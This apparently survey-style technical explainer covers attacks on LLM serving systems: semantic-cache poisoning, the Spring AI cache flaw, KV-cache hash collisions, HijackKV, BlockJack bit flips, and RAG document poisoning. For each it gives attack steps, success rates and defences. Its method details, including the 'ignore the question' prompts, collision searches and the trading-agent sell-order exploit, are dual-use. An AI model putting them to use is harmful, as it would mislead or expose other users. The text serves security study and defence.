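1. The attacker asks "What is our refund policy for late deliveries?" and adds a sentence telling the model to answer that there are no refunds. The cache holds nothing similar, so the prompt goes to the model, which complies. The cache stores the false answer with the embedding of the attacker's whole prompt.
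2. An employee of the furniture retailer asks the same question without the extra sentence. Its embedding scores 0.93 against the stored one.
3. Since 0.93 is above 0.9, the cache returns the false answer. The employee never sees the attacker's wording, and the model never receives the employee's question.

The extra sentence determines the answer but moves the embedding only a little, because most of the prompt is still about refunds and late deliveries. The attacker can check whether the attack worked by asking the question without the extra sentence.

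A score of 0.93 is realistic, since Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged that on Microsoft's Azure with one public collection of questions. Their study, *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, was presented at the NDSS conference in February 2026 and comes from some of the researchers behind PromptPeek.

### What a higher threshold does

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would stop this attack but also reject legitimate matches. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

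| New question | Stored question | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy for late deliveries | The attacker's version | 0.93 | false answer | false answer | miss |
| The same question, reworded | An honest version | 0.91 | correct answer | correct answer | miss |
| The same question, without the question mark | An honest version | 0.98 | correct answer | correct answer | correct answer |
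| Refund policy for damaged deliveries | An honest version about late ones | 0.86 | wrong answer | miss | miss |

At a threshold of 0.95 the cache matches little more than typing differences, so it saves much less, while at 0.80 it makes mistakes even without an attacker. The documentation of Redisson, which makes software for the Redis database, describes the same trade-off and warns that a cache with a low threshold can return a response to a question the user did not ask.

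It is unclear at what similarity threshold attacks begin to fail. In tests by Wu and colleagues on GPTCache, the attack success rate stayed stable until the threshold passed 0.95, then dropped sharply. This seems inconsistent with their own similarity scores, since the simplest planted prompts averaged only 0.87 on the same collection of questions. The other study found a gradual decline between 0.75 and 0.90. Both studies plot attack success against the threshold but not the legitimate matches lost at each setting, so an operator would have to measure those losses on the service's own traffic.

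### Four things the attacker has to get right

Wu and colleagues break the attack into four requirements:

1. The model must give the chosen answer. The attacker writes the whole prompt, so ordinary prompting is enough. They can ask for the answer directly, supply false background that makes it seem right, or tell the model to ignore the question and print something else.
2. The planted prompt must resemble the target question. An attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model starts the prompt with the target question itself. One who has a copy of the embedding model can also adjust the opening words automatically to raise the score.
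3. Other people's entries must not interfere. If a genuine entry matches the attacker's prompt, the cache answers from that entry and stores nothing new. A genuine entry can also score higher than the planted one when the victim asks. The attacker can wait for such entries to expire or push them out with unrelated questions.
4. The false answer must stay in the cache, so the attacker has to plant it again whenever it disappears.

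They tested GPTCache and the semantic caches of three cloud companies. In each case they made 500 attempts with 1,000 other questions already stored. The threshold was 0.75 on AWS and 0.8 elsewhere. The table shows how often the target question returned an answer with the attacker's meaning.

| Way of getting the false answer | AWS | Alibaba | Azure | GPTCache | GPTCache, embedding model known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
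| Direct request | 79% | 92% | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| False background | 76% | 77% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| "Ignore the question" instruction | 87% | 93% | 91% | 94% | 98% |

Knowing the embedding model helped the attacker only a little. The attack also worked on cached images. Adding a company's logo to the picture succeeded in 78% of attempts when the attacker didn't know the model and 84% when they did.

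The researchers attacked their own application on each of the three clouds. Each cache belongs to one cloud customer's application, so a planted answer reaches that application's users, not other companies on the same cloud. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when the study appeared.

A victim can get the false answer without using the attacker's exact wording. Wu and colleagues took 20 poisoned questions on GPTCache and had a model reword each 20 times. On average, 95.7% of the rewordings returned the false answer. When the attacker had tuned the prompt to the embedding model, the average fell to 70.0%, because tuning fits the planted prompt to one phrasing.

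The attack's success depended on how similar the other cache entries were to the target question, but little on how many there were. A popular topic is therefore harder to poison while the cache holds genuine answers about it.

### Keeping the answer in place

GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest first. Wu and colleagues simulated 500 users who each sent 40 requests every three hours, or about 1.9 requests a second in total. If every request created a new entry, the cache would replace all its entries in about nine minutes, and the attacker would have to replant the false answer about that often.

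Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default. To keep a false answer in the cache, an attacker would have to replant it about 8,600 times a day, which Wu and colleagues estimate would cost $0.90 at 1,000 tokens per request.

An honest user may get in first, however. Unless reading an entry extends its life, the attacker's repeat has no effect until the old entry has gone, because it would match that entry and store nothing. If honest users ask the question once a minute on average and the attacker replants within a second of each expiry, the chance that an honest question arrives in the gap is

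$$1 - e^{-1/60} \approx 1.7\%.$$

The genuine answer would then also last only ten seconds, after which the attacker could try again. The gap matters more on a busier topic. If honest users ask once a second, the genuine answer is cached before the attacker's about 63% of the time.

### Planting an answer from unrelated text

Wu and colleagues built each planted prompt from the target question, although tuning it to a known embedding model could turn those words into gibberish. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from a harmful instruction unrelated to the victim's question. Their program, CacheAttack, searches for text to add at the end that moves the whole prompt's embedding close to that of the victim's question. It tries up to 1,000 changes, giving priority to those that keep the text fairly natural.

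The attacker cannot see the service's embedding model, so they search using a public one. The first version of CacheAttack checks each candidate on the real service and uses response times to recognise a cache hit. It has to wait for the cache to expire between checks. The second version checks candidates on the attacker's own machine and sends only the promising ones to the service.

The main test used GPTCache with a threshold of 0.8, the model Qwen3-8B, and 50 honest questions. With the second version of the attack, the cache returned the attacker's entry for 83.1% of the questions, and 77.1% of the questions received an answer that followed the attacker's instruction. The model had not always complied with that instruction when the entry was created, which may explain most of the gap. The first version did slightly better, at 86.9% and 81.1%. On the cloud services, the second version's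 hit rate was 78.2% for AWS and 86.7% for Azure.

How well the attack transfers to an unseen embedding model depends heavily on which model the attacker searched with. These are the hit rates for four small public models, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model used for the search | MiniLM in the cache | GTE in the cache | E5 in the cache | BGE in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93% | 79% | 54% | 50% |
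| GTE | 80% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| E5 | 56% | 60% | 94% | 82% |
| BGE | 51% | 56% | 87% | 93% |

The main test searched with BGE and attacked E5, the most favourable to the attacker of the twelve pairings of different models. The average over all twelve is 64%, so an attacker who picks a model at random should expect to do worse than in the main test, though even the worst pairing worked about half the time. Changing the model that writes the answers made little difference, with hit rates from 81.0% to 84.6% across five models.

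A false answer does more damage when an agent acts on it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a cache that stores an agent's tool calls with their results. The attack reduced the share of tasks in which the agent chose the right tool from 93.2% to 8.7%. Since 9.4% of the attempts failed to hit a planted entry, this is roughly the drop we would expect if every hit led to the wrong tool.

In a separate demonstration, the attacker got a trading assistant to produce an answer that included an order to sell 5,000 shares, and GPTCache stored that answer. When another user later asked about market news, the question matched the stored entry, and the assistant sold the shares from that user's account. Without the attack, the assistant had given cautious advice and made no trade.

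### Is the weakness unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues argue that this vulnerability follows from the purpose of a semantic key. The cache is useful only if reworded questions get similar keys, but this also lets an attacker approach a target gradually, keeping each change that raises the similarity score. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 does not allow this gradual search. Changing one bit of the input should flip each bit of the hash with a probability of one half, which cryptographers call the *avalanche effect*, so an attacker trying to match a particular hash cannot tell whether a change has brought them any closer.

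The paper contains one proof, and it covers much less than this. Let $h$ be the probability that the cache returns a certain stored answer to a random question, and $g$ the probability that this answer would be correct. Then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{hit}] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{g}{h}.$$

If an answer is right for 5% of questions but the cache returns it for 8%, at least 37.5% of those hits are wrong. If the cache returns it for only 4%, the lower bound is −25%, which is uninformative. The result applies to any cache that returns an answer more often than the answer is right, with or without an attacker and regardless of the embedding model.

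The rest of the argument is an analogy with hashing, which is loose for caches that use a similarity threshold. Hash matches are exact, so if A matches B and B matches C, A matches C. This isn't always true of threshold matches, because two questions that each score 0.9 against a third can score as little as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 against each other.

A bigger gap is that a useful key only has to group questions with the same correct answer, and the argument doesn't show that it must also group questions with different answers. In principle, an embedding model could detect the attacker's extra instruction and place the prompt far from the targeted question. The experiments are strong evidence that current models often fail to do this, but they don't prove that every model must fail.

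Better embedding models may not be enough to stop these attacks. In the simplest attack by Wu and colleagues, the planted prompts are about the target question, so it is reasonable for an embedding model to place them close to it. The flaw is the cache's rule that similar questions can share an answer.

### The Spring AI flaw

Spring AI is a framework for adding language models to Java applications. On 2 December 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw in its Redis semantic cache, CVE-2026-59417, which allowed both poisoning and accidental leaks. Torres (2026) explains in *Cross-User Information Disclosure and Cache Poisoning in Spring AI Redis Semantic Cache* that the software separated entries only by a hash of the system prompt, not by user, session or tenant.

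That separation does not keep tenants apart in a service like the shops' assistant, where they all have the same system prompt. The furniture retailer's questions would be cached together with the electronics shop's. Entries written through the usual component, the `SemanticCacheAdvisor`, also never expired, so an attacker would not have had to plant a false answer again.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59417* (2026) lists a severity of 9.1 out of 10, assigned by VMware. The score is based on an attacker being able to reach the application over the network without logging in, and on high potential harm to confidentiality and integrity. An application that requires a login would be somewhat less exposed. On the day of the disclosure, OffSeq had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

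The cache had an earlier isolation problem. Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026), an advisory from 20 August, warned that the hash could let unrelated system prompts share answers. The title suggests that the software kept too little of the hash. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59308* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at only 4.2. The August fix separated system prompts from one another but did not separate users of the same prompt.

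Versions 2.0.3, 2.0.2.1, 1.1.10 and 1.0.11 fix the December flaw. Spring (2026) announced version 2.0.3 on 20 November, so operators who upgraded promptly had the fix twelve days before the disclosure. Because old entries did not expire, emptying the cache as well would be prudent.

The same design can leak data when nobody is attacking. The blog tianpan.co (2026) gives an example in which Jane and Bob each write that they cannot log in and give their email address. The two messages are similar enough to match, so Bob receives the answer meant for Jane, including her password reset link. According to the blog, this happens because companies introduce these caches as a way to save money, so the performance team reviews the design and the safety team never sees it.

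### What each defence stops

The table compares the main defences. Some entries are inferences from how the defence works, because nobody has tested them all side by side.

| Defence | Poisoning by another tenant | Poisoning within a tenant | Accidental leak between tenants | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each tenant | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Tenants cannot reuse each other's answers |
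| Separate cache for each user | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Little reuse remains |
| Checking the stored answer against the new question | Mostly stopped for factual questions | Mostly stopped for factual questions | Often missed | An extra model pass on every hit |
| Storing only reviewed answers | Stopped if the review is sound | Stopped if the review is sound | Stopped if the review is sound | Staff time, and new questions always miss |
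| Short expiry | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened | Fewer hits |
| Not storing personal or tool-using answers | Stopped only for those answers | Stopped only for those answers | Mostly stopped | Those requests always run the model |

The natural starting point is to give each tenant a separate cache and have the server choose the tenant from the authenticated identity. But a tenant can contain people who do not trust each other. If the furniture retailer puts the assistant on its public website, every visitor belongs to the same tenant, and any of them can plant a false refund policy for the rest. A separate cache for each visitor would prevent that, but it would also remove most of the benefit of caching because, as Wu and colleagues point out, one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

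A secret salt is no substitute, because it does little to separate similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues added the same secret text to every prompt before computing its embedding, to try to block attacks prepared on another model. This lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

Filters that inspect each prompt by itself also do poorly, since a request to introduce a little-known brand is harmless until the cache returns the result to someone who asked for the best one. Wu and colleagues tried three:

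- A filter for unnatural text caught almost every planted prompt, but on average only 22% of the prompts it flagged were malicious.
- Rewording each prompt before the lookup stopped just 6% of direct requests from an attacker without access to the embedding model.
- A vote among three prompt-injection detectors caught at least 95% of the "ignore the question" prompts, but only a third of the direct requests. It caught none of the false-background prompts unless the attacker had tuned them to the embedding model.

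GPTCache already has a second check of the match, in which another model compares the new question with the stored one. The planted prompts passed it, because they resemble the question. Wu and colleagues instead propose comparing the new question with the stored *answer*. A small language model calculates how surprising the answer's tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are as a reply to question $q$, a measure called *perplexity*:

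$$\text{PPL}(w \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. If the perplexity is too high, the server can discard the match and run the model as usual.

This check caught 81% to 85% of the answers planted without access to the embedding model, and 90% to 100% of those planted with it. Between 82% and 93% of the answers it flagged were malicious. For direct requests without access, it caught 84% of planted answers, and 92% of the answers it flagged were malicious. If the test contained equal numbers of honest and planted answers, those two figures imply that the check wrongly rejected about 7% of honest matches. Each wrong rejection only requires one ordinary run of the model, so an operator could reasonably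 use a stricter setting.

The check is weaker on matters of opinion, because an answer that recommends an obscure brand of virtual-reality headset is a plausible reply to a question about the best one. The check would also do little to protect Bob, since Jane's reset link fits his question well.

An operator can also limit who writes to the cache. In the strictest version, staff approve a list of common questions and answers, and users can only read them. Neither study tested this, but it removes the step both attacks depend on. At a minimum, the operator should disable any option that lets users skip the lookup and still store the result. GPTCache has such an option, meant for people who want a fresh answer, and it lets an attacker plant an entry even when a genuine entry would have matched.

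Expiry limits how long a planted or leaked answer lasts, but a very short lifetime defeats the purpose of the cache. If people ask a question $\lambda$ times a minute on average and entries last $T$ minutes, the share of requests that the cache can answer is

$$\frac{\lambda T}{1 + \lambda T}.$$

If a question comes up once a minute, cache entries that last ten seconds would serve only 14% of requests, while entries that last an hour would serve 98%. Redisson's documentation uses one hour in its example for Spring AI's cache. A ten-second lifetime makes sense only for questions that arrive every few seconds, such as those about breaking news.

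Answers that contain personal data or trigger a tool should stay out of a shared cache. The application can mark an answer as not to be stored whenever it looked up an account, fetched a tenant's private documents or called a tool while preparing it. It then does not need to search the text for personal details, which the tests of SafeKV showed to be error-prone. This rule would have kept the sell order out of the trading assistant's cache, but it would not protect the retailer's public refund policy, which is neither personal nor the result of a tool call.

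## Can an attacker corrupt or redirect a model's stored state?

Yes. Until February 2025, a customer could make a shared vLLM server reuse the wrong part of its KV cache by sending a carefully built prompt. vLLM has fixed that flaw, but a newer attack that also uses only ordinary prompts works against caches that reuse a passage's state wherever the passage appears. An attacker who runs a program on the same machine may be able to alter the block table, though researchers have done this with real memory faults only under favourable conditions.

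### Two texts with the same fingerprint

If two different blocks of text have the same fingerprint (a *collision*), the server treats them as identical, and the model uses one block's keys and values in place of the other's.

vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, which is designed for speed. Python mixes a random secret into the hashes of text but not into those of whole numbers, and tokens are whole numbers. The only unpredictable ingredient was `None`, the empty value that stood in for a previous fingerprint at the start of a prompt. Up to Python 3.11, its hash depended on a memory address that usually changed each time the program started. Python 3.12 made it a constant, so anyone could calculate a server's fingerprints on their own computer. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the US government's record of the flaw, names this change as what made an attack more feasible.

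Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, showed how cheap the attack was. (This is a different group from the one behind PromptPeek.) Their attacker writes 12 tokens of a 16-token block, then searches for four more that give the block a chosen fingerprint. Simple trial and error would take about $2^{64}$ attempts. But the hash function processes one token at a time, and an attacker can run each step backwards. They can therefore calculate forwards through the first two extra tokens and backwards from the target through the last two, and look for a value that appears on both sides. With up to $2^{31}$ values on one side and $2^{34}$ on the other, the expected number of matches is about

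$$\frac{2^{31} \times 2^{34}}{2^{64}} = 2.$$

The search took about half an hour on two processor cores and cost about $0.05.

A system prompt is the most valuable target because every user of an application shares it. It is hard to poison, since constant use keeps the genuine version in the cache. However, several chat services, including Grok and Kimi, put the date in their system prompts, so one block changes every day. An attacker can submit a colliding version of the next day's prompt a few minutes early, and everyone then uses the planted block until the date changes again. The attacker has to know the system prompt and probably also has to send raw text to the server, because a chat application would put its own system prompt in front of the attacker's text.

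Wu and colleagues tried this on their own server, with the structure of Grok 3's published system prompt and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their planted block gave a false name for a popular Python package, which could lead a coding assistant to recommend malicious software. It was one of six attacks they tested, using vLLM 0.6.4 and GPTCache 0.1.44:

| Attack | What the attacker submits | Result |
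|---|---|---|
| System prompt collision | A block with the same fingerprint as part of the system prompt | The planted instruction changed later answers |
| Whole-prompt collision | Harmless code with the same fingerprint as malicious code | A code reviewer then passed the malicious code |
| Collision within a prompt | Malicious code with the same fingerprint as an earlier, harmless block | The reviewer overlooked the malicious code |
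| Image collision | A distorted picture with the same pixel data as a forbidden one | A moderator then passed the forbidden picture |
| Semantic poisoning | Questions similar to the victim's, with a harmful addition | 66% of test questions hit a planted entry on average |
| Semantic poisoning with RAG | The same, with retrieved documents added | Similar success with 100 planted questions instead of 500 |

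The third attack involves no other customer. The malicious block has the same fingerprint as the harmless block, so when the server reaches it, the server loads the harmless block's state a second time and the model never processes the malicious code.

The two semantic attacks work like those on GPTCache in the previous section, but here success fell sharply once the similarity threshold passed 0.75, whereas in the earlier tests it did not do so until 0.95. A safe threshold therefore seems to depend on the questions and on how the attacker words the planted prompt. The gain from RAG is also uncertain, because that test used a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.8, which makes matches easier with or without retrieved documents.

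GPTCache has since adopted an optional check in which a language model reviews each cache hit. The check reduced the average success rate of semantic poisoning from 66% to 27%, but it can delay an answer by 0.2 to 3 seconds, which uses up much of the time that a semantic cache saves.

### Repairing the fingerprints

vLLM fixed the prefix flaw in version 0.7.2 by making the starting value unpredictable again. An attacker can then no longer prepare a collision in advance and has to send messages until one happens to collide. With $N$ possible fingerprints, $K$ of them in the cache and $m$ new ones in each message, the expected number of messages is

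$$\frac{N}{mK} = \frac{2^{64}}{25 \times 1{,}250{,}000} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{11}.$$

Wu and colleagues round this up to $2^{40}$ messages and estimate the cost at $88 million. Even then, the attacker would hit a random entry rather than the one they wanted. But this secret value is the same for everyone on the server, unlike a per-tenant cache salt, so it doesn't stop customers from probing each other's entries.

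SHA-256, now vLLM's default, adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. ByteDance's AIBrix has also added a random value. LMDeploy and Alibaba's rtp-llm used fast hash functions too. Their developers had confirmed the problem when the study appeared, but the study lists no fix for either.

OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), the advisory for the vLLM flaw, rates its severity at only 2.6 out of 10, on the assumption that the attack is difficult and the damage limited. The difficulty seems doubtful because the search takes half an hour and costs five cents, although the attacker still needs the right timing and knowledge of the prompts in use. The US cybersecurity agency's February 2025 assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), records no exploitation.

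### Pictures with the same pixels

vLLM also caches processed images. As MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) explains, it identified each image by its raw pixel data and ignored the width and height. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 can contain the same 3,000 pixels in the same order, so they had the same fingerprint.

To exploit this, Wu and colleagues instructed a vision model to moderate an imaginary cat lovers' club and reject photos of dogs. They sent a dog photo with altered dimensions, which made it unrecognisable. The model found no dog, and the server cached the processed image. When they then sent the original photo, it matched the cached entry and the moderator let it through. The attack also works with two images that have identical pixel data but different colour palettes.

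vLLM 0.9.0 fixes this by converting images to a standard colour format and including their dimensions in the hash. MITRE lists versions from 0.7.0 as affected, but the experiments used 0.6.4, so operators of older versions should not assume they are safe.

SGLang made a different mistake by keeping only 30 bits of the 256-bit SHA-256 hash it computed for some images. An attacker would need about $2^{30}$ (one billion) attempts to find an image that matches a particular hash, but only about $2^{15}$ (33,000) to find any two images with the same hash. A later version kept 64 bits, but the researchers still produced a collision by changing the last few pixels. For images already on the GPU, SGLang used a fast hash that an attacker could reverse directly. SGLang's developers confirmed the problem.

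### Harmless text after an attacker's text

Suppose now that every fingerprint is unique and the server matches text correctly. Exact prefix matching then prevents one customer from corrupting another's state. If two prompts start with the same $S$ tokens, the stored keys and values $\tilde{K}, \tilde{V}$ are equal to those that a fresh calculation would produce:

$$\tilde{K}_{1:S} = K_{1:S}, \qquad \tilde{V}_{1:S} = V_{1:S}.$$

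Under exact prefix matching, an attacker can put an entry in the cache that a victim later reuses, but the victim's own request would have created the same entry. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why exact prefix matching blocks its attack, which targets position-independent reuse.

Keys and values depend on the preceding text, so the same passage can have many different stored states. HijackKV takes advantage of this as follows:

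1. The attacker chooses a passage that other customers are likely to use, such as a delivery company's public page about late parcels.
2. They send it to the service with a specially built piece of text in front.
3. The server computes the page's keys and values, which now carry the influence of the attacker's text, and stores them.
4. An employee of the furniture retailer sends the same page with a question about compensation. The server recognises the page and reuses the stored state.
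5. The model gives the attacker's answer.

The employee's prompt contains none of the attacker's words, so a prompt filter would detect nothing suspicious. This is the main difference from prompt injection, which requires the malicious text to appear in the victim's prompt.

The attacker builds the opening text on their own machine. A program repeatedly replaces tokens in it, choosing replacements that make the false answer more likely. It chooses them using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the output. In one test, the resulting 32-token text worked every time. A plain instruction to give the false answer worked in 17.5% of cases, and a longer passage of misinformation in 23.5%.

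### How reliable the attack is

The main experiment used three models with about eight billion parameters and 200 questions from each of four collections, two of them medical. HijackKV's reported success rate, which counts any change to the answer, averaged 94%. In the same results, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in about 90% of cases on average.

Services with this type of cache usually recompute part of the reused state, because a passage's old context causes mistakes even without an attack. The next table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared under three methods of choosing which tokens to recompute. All tests used one collection of general-knowledge questions. Unless the table lists a different setting, 30% of the victim's context came from the poisoned cache, the server recomputed 10% of that part, and the attacker had a copy of the model.

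| Condition | Attacker's answer appeared |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 85% to 94% |
| Only 10% of the context came from the cache | 53% to 71% |
| Server recomputed 50% of the reused part | 31% to 49% |
| 1,024 unrelated tokens came before the question | 48% to 58% |
| Attack built on an 8-billion model, used on a 70-billion one | 35% to 38% |
| Attack built on an 8-billion model, used on a 4-billion one | 9% to 14% |

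Zhang and colleagues describe the second row as a 10% hit rate, but the 10% is the share of the victim's context that came from the cache. The attack still needs the victim's request to match the poisoned entry.

Without access to the target model, an attacker has much less control over what the answer becomes but can still change many answers. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack changed about 75% of answers, and about half of those changed to the one the attacker wanted. On the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, it changed 88% of answers, mostly to ones the attacker did not want.

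The experiments assumed that the attacker could get the poisoned entry into the cache. In practice, a popular passage probably already has a genuine entry, while a victim may never use a rare one. The best targets are therefore moderately popular documents, such as shared code files or company documents. The attacker could use response times to check whether a passage is already cached, but each check may add or refresh an entry.

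### Making reuse safer

Recomputing more tokens weakens HijackKV but reduces the benefit of reusing the cache. When the server recomputed 80% of the reused tokens, the attacker's answer still appeared in 11.5% of cases, and the recomputation overhead was about 3.5 times that at 20%. Attackers can also account for recomputation in their search. When two existing defences deleted half of the KV cache, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, partly because the defences kept poisoned entries that looked important.

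Zhang and colleagues recommend recomputing the most influential entries and compressing irrelevant ones, so that most of the state comes from the user's own request. They also suggest that the server should refuse to reuse an entry if it differs too much from a freshly computed one. They do not test that rule, and their measurements suggest that a strict limit would reject much legitimate reuse. Ordinary changes in the preceding text altered keys by about 50% and values by about 25%, while a 20% change was enough to affect the output.

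A simpler defence is to give each tenant a separate cache, which keeps the attacker's entry away from other tenants. Another is to compute each document's state on its own in advance, so that no earlier text influences it. Some RAG systems already do this, and HijackKV is less applicable to them.

### A wrong number in the block table

BlockJack, the attack by Wang and colleagues, changes the block table without altering the cached text or its fingerprints. Better hashes and cache salts cannot prevent this, because the server has already found the right blocks before the attack changes the table.

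In the earlier example, the retailer's question is in block 1 and the electronics shop's is in block 3. In binary, these numbers are 01 and 11, so flipping a single bit in either customer's entry redirects it to the other's question.

The flip must happen after the server has stored the relevant parts of both prompts and while it is still generating the answer. The attacker also needs to know which block holds the victim's text. A newly started vLLM server assigns block numbers in order, so the attacker can predict them and send dummy requests to get a suitable number for their own block. This stops working once the server has used every block. The attacker might then reach a random customer's text or nothing useful, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often each happens.

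To study the effects, they first changed block-table entries in software. A single wrong entry exposed another user's text in all seven models they tried, which had one to nine billion parameters. In their example, someone who asked about flu received advice on treating another user's stage 2 lung cancer.

They then tested whether an attacker could make medical advice less urgent, using 248 scenarios based on real patient messages. The victim described their symptoms, and the attacker sent a mild version of the same complaint. In one case, the victim reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The normal answer warned of a possible heart attack and advised immediate care. After the redirect, the answer discussed food and stress and suggested a consultation.

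Five language models judged the answers. Depending on the model and the judge, 5.2% to 41.1% of the redirected answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the victim's question. Most of these were one step less urgent on a four-step scale.

The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. For the smallest Llama model, one judge's figure was 5.2% and another's was 31.9%. The researchers had checked how well the judges recognised an answer meant for a different patient, but not how well they rated urgency. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage, since every judge placed both Gemma models among the three most affected.

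### From simulated faults to real ones

The medical results come from simulated faults. The physical demonstration used Rowhammer on a much simpler system:

| | Simulated faults | Physical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Server with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | Desktop processor (Intel Core i5-6400) with DDR4 memory |
| Software | Development version of vLLM for GPUs | Official vLLM 0.25.0 release for ordinary processors |
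| Models | Seven, with 1 to 9 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters |
| How the entry changed | The researchers overwrote it directly | Repeated memory access flipped a bit |
| Result | Text exposed in all seven models; up to 41.1% less urgent advice | Text exposed in 3 of 10 campaigns; answers altered in 8 of 10 |

Each physical campaign lasted up to 90 minutes. Across the 20 campaigns, the researchers had 142 opportunities to flip a bit at the right time. They changed the entry as planned in 70 of them, and the expected text appeared in 60 answers. A successful flip took about 15 seconds of hammering.

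The researchers had two advantages that BlockJack's unprivileged attacker would not have. They used a kernel module, which runs with full control of the operating system, to place the block table on a vulnerable part of the memory. They also paused vLLM while hammering, because its memory use slowed the attack. In a separate test without the kernel module, they placed the table correctly in 36 of 302 attempts. Each attempt took several minutes, and each failure required a restart.

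Commercial services mostly run large models on GPUs, where current vLLM versions keep the block table in GPU memory for most models. Other researchers have caused bit flips in GPU memory, including memory with error correction, but Wang and colleagues did not attempt the complete attack on a GPU. BlockJack therefore shows that the software has a serious flaw, but not that an outsider could exploit it on a typical cloud service today.

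The proposed fix is *assignment validation*. The server keeps a separate record of which blocks the scheduler assigned to each request, checks each block table entry against that record before using it, and rejects any mismatch. The researchers reported the flaw to the developers of vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026, and vLLM's developers confirmed it a week later. The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, an engine derived from it, wrote patches that rejected every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests. Simulated attacks also worked on SGLang, but the researchers mention no patch for it.

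Assignment validation slows the server somewhat, though the researchers give no figure. Cloudflare's block-tag check, which serves a similar purpose, reduced throughput by less than 1% under light load. Giving each tenant a separate server would also prevent redirection between tenants, but the operator would lose the savings from processing their requests together.

### Changing the cached numbers directly

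Some attacks require an attacker who can already alter the cached keys and values. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) describe one, called History Swapping, in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* The attacker can read and write the cache, for example while data travels between machines, and replaces part of the model's stored state during an answer with state from another topic. Ganesh and colleagues tried to steer an explanation of espresso towards the life cycle of stars.

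The subject changed in 64 of 324 test configurations, and only when the attacker replaced the state in every layer of the model. Judging by the test design, 108 configurations replaced every layer, so the success rate among them would be 59%. In other runs, the text became repetitive or incoherent. The experiment used only one pair of subjects, so it gives little evidence of how precisely an attacker could control an answer.

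*CacheTrap* (2025) needs to flip only one bit in the cached values. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, this made the model choose the attacker's label nearly 100% of the time for most labels. The attack did not change the model's weights or the user's input, so the model's accuracy was normal when the attacker did not flip the bit.

Later papers disagree about how much of the CacheTrap attack its creators demonstrated on real hardware. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes a physical bit flip on an Nvidia A6000 GPU that validated the attack chain. Wang and colleagues say only that CacheTrap's creators separately reproduced an existing bit-flip benchmark.

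*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) considers the same type of fault in a block that several requests share. Most flips changed the answers but left them coherent, and the damage persisted for later requests that used the block. Assignment validation would not detect this, because the block table is still correct. To detect it, the server would need to store a checksum of the block's contents and verify it each time a request reused the block.

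## How can a few planted documents control what a retrieval system says, and what stops them?

A planted document controls an answer when the search returns it and the model relies on it. A single well-written passage can meet both conditions, even in a store of millions. Systems are harder to manipulate if they search several times, or if they answer from each passage separately and enough genuine passages contain the right answer.

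### Two conditions for a false answer

Suppose a supplier can upload manuals to the furniture retailer's document store, and one manual contains a paragraph saying that the shop gives no refunds for late deliveries. An employee asks the assistant about the refund policy. The search first has to rank that paragraph among the few passages that go into the prompt (the *retrieval condition*). The model then has to answer from it and not from the genuine policy (the *generation condition*). For one planted passage,

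$$\Pr[\text{false answer}] = \Pr[\text{retrieved}] \times \Pr[\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved}].$$

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out these conditions and built the first attack of this kind around them. Each planted text combines a copy of the target question with a false passage of about 30 words. The copy makes the text closely resemble the question. GPT-4 writes the false passage and rewrites it until it misleads a test model.

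The researchers tested the attack on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answers in Wikipedia. They added five planted texts for each of 100 target questions to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system retrieved five texts per question and passed them to Google's PaLM 2, which gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. When the planted texts contained only a copy of the question, they always reached the prompt, but the attack worked 3% of the time. It worked 69% of the time when they contained only the false passage, although about half of them reached the prompt.

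Only five texts were planted among 2.7 million, but the model saw just the five texts that the search returned, and on average 4.8 of those were planted. The 97% figure therefore mostly measures what a model does when nearly all the text it is given is planted.

### One, two or three planted passages out of five

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The last column of the table shows what the result of a simple vote would be if every genuine passage gave the right answer.

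| Planted | Genuine | Model gave the false answer | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48% | right, 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 76% | right, 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | false, 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | false, 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | false, 5 to 0 |

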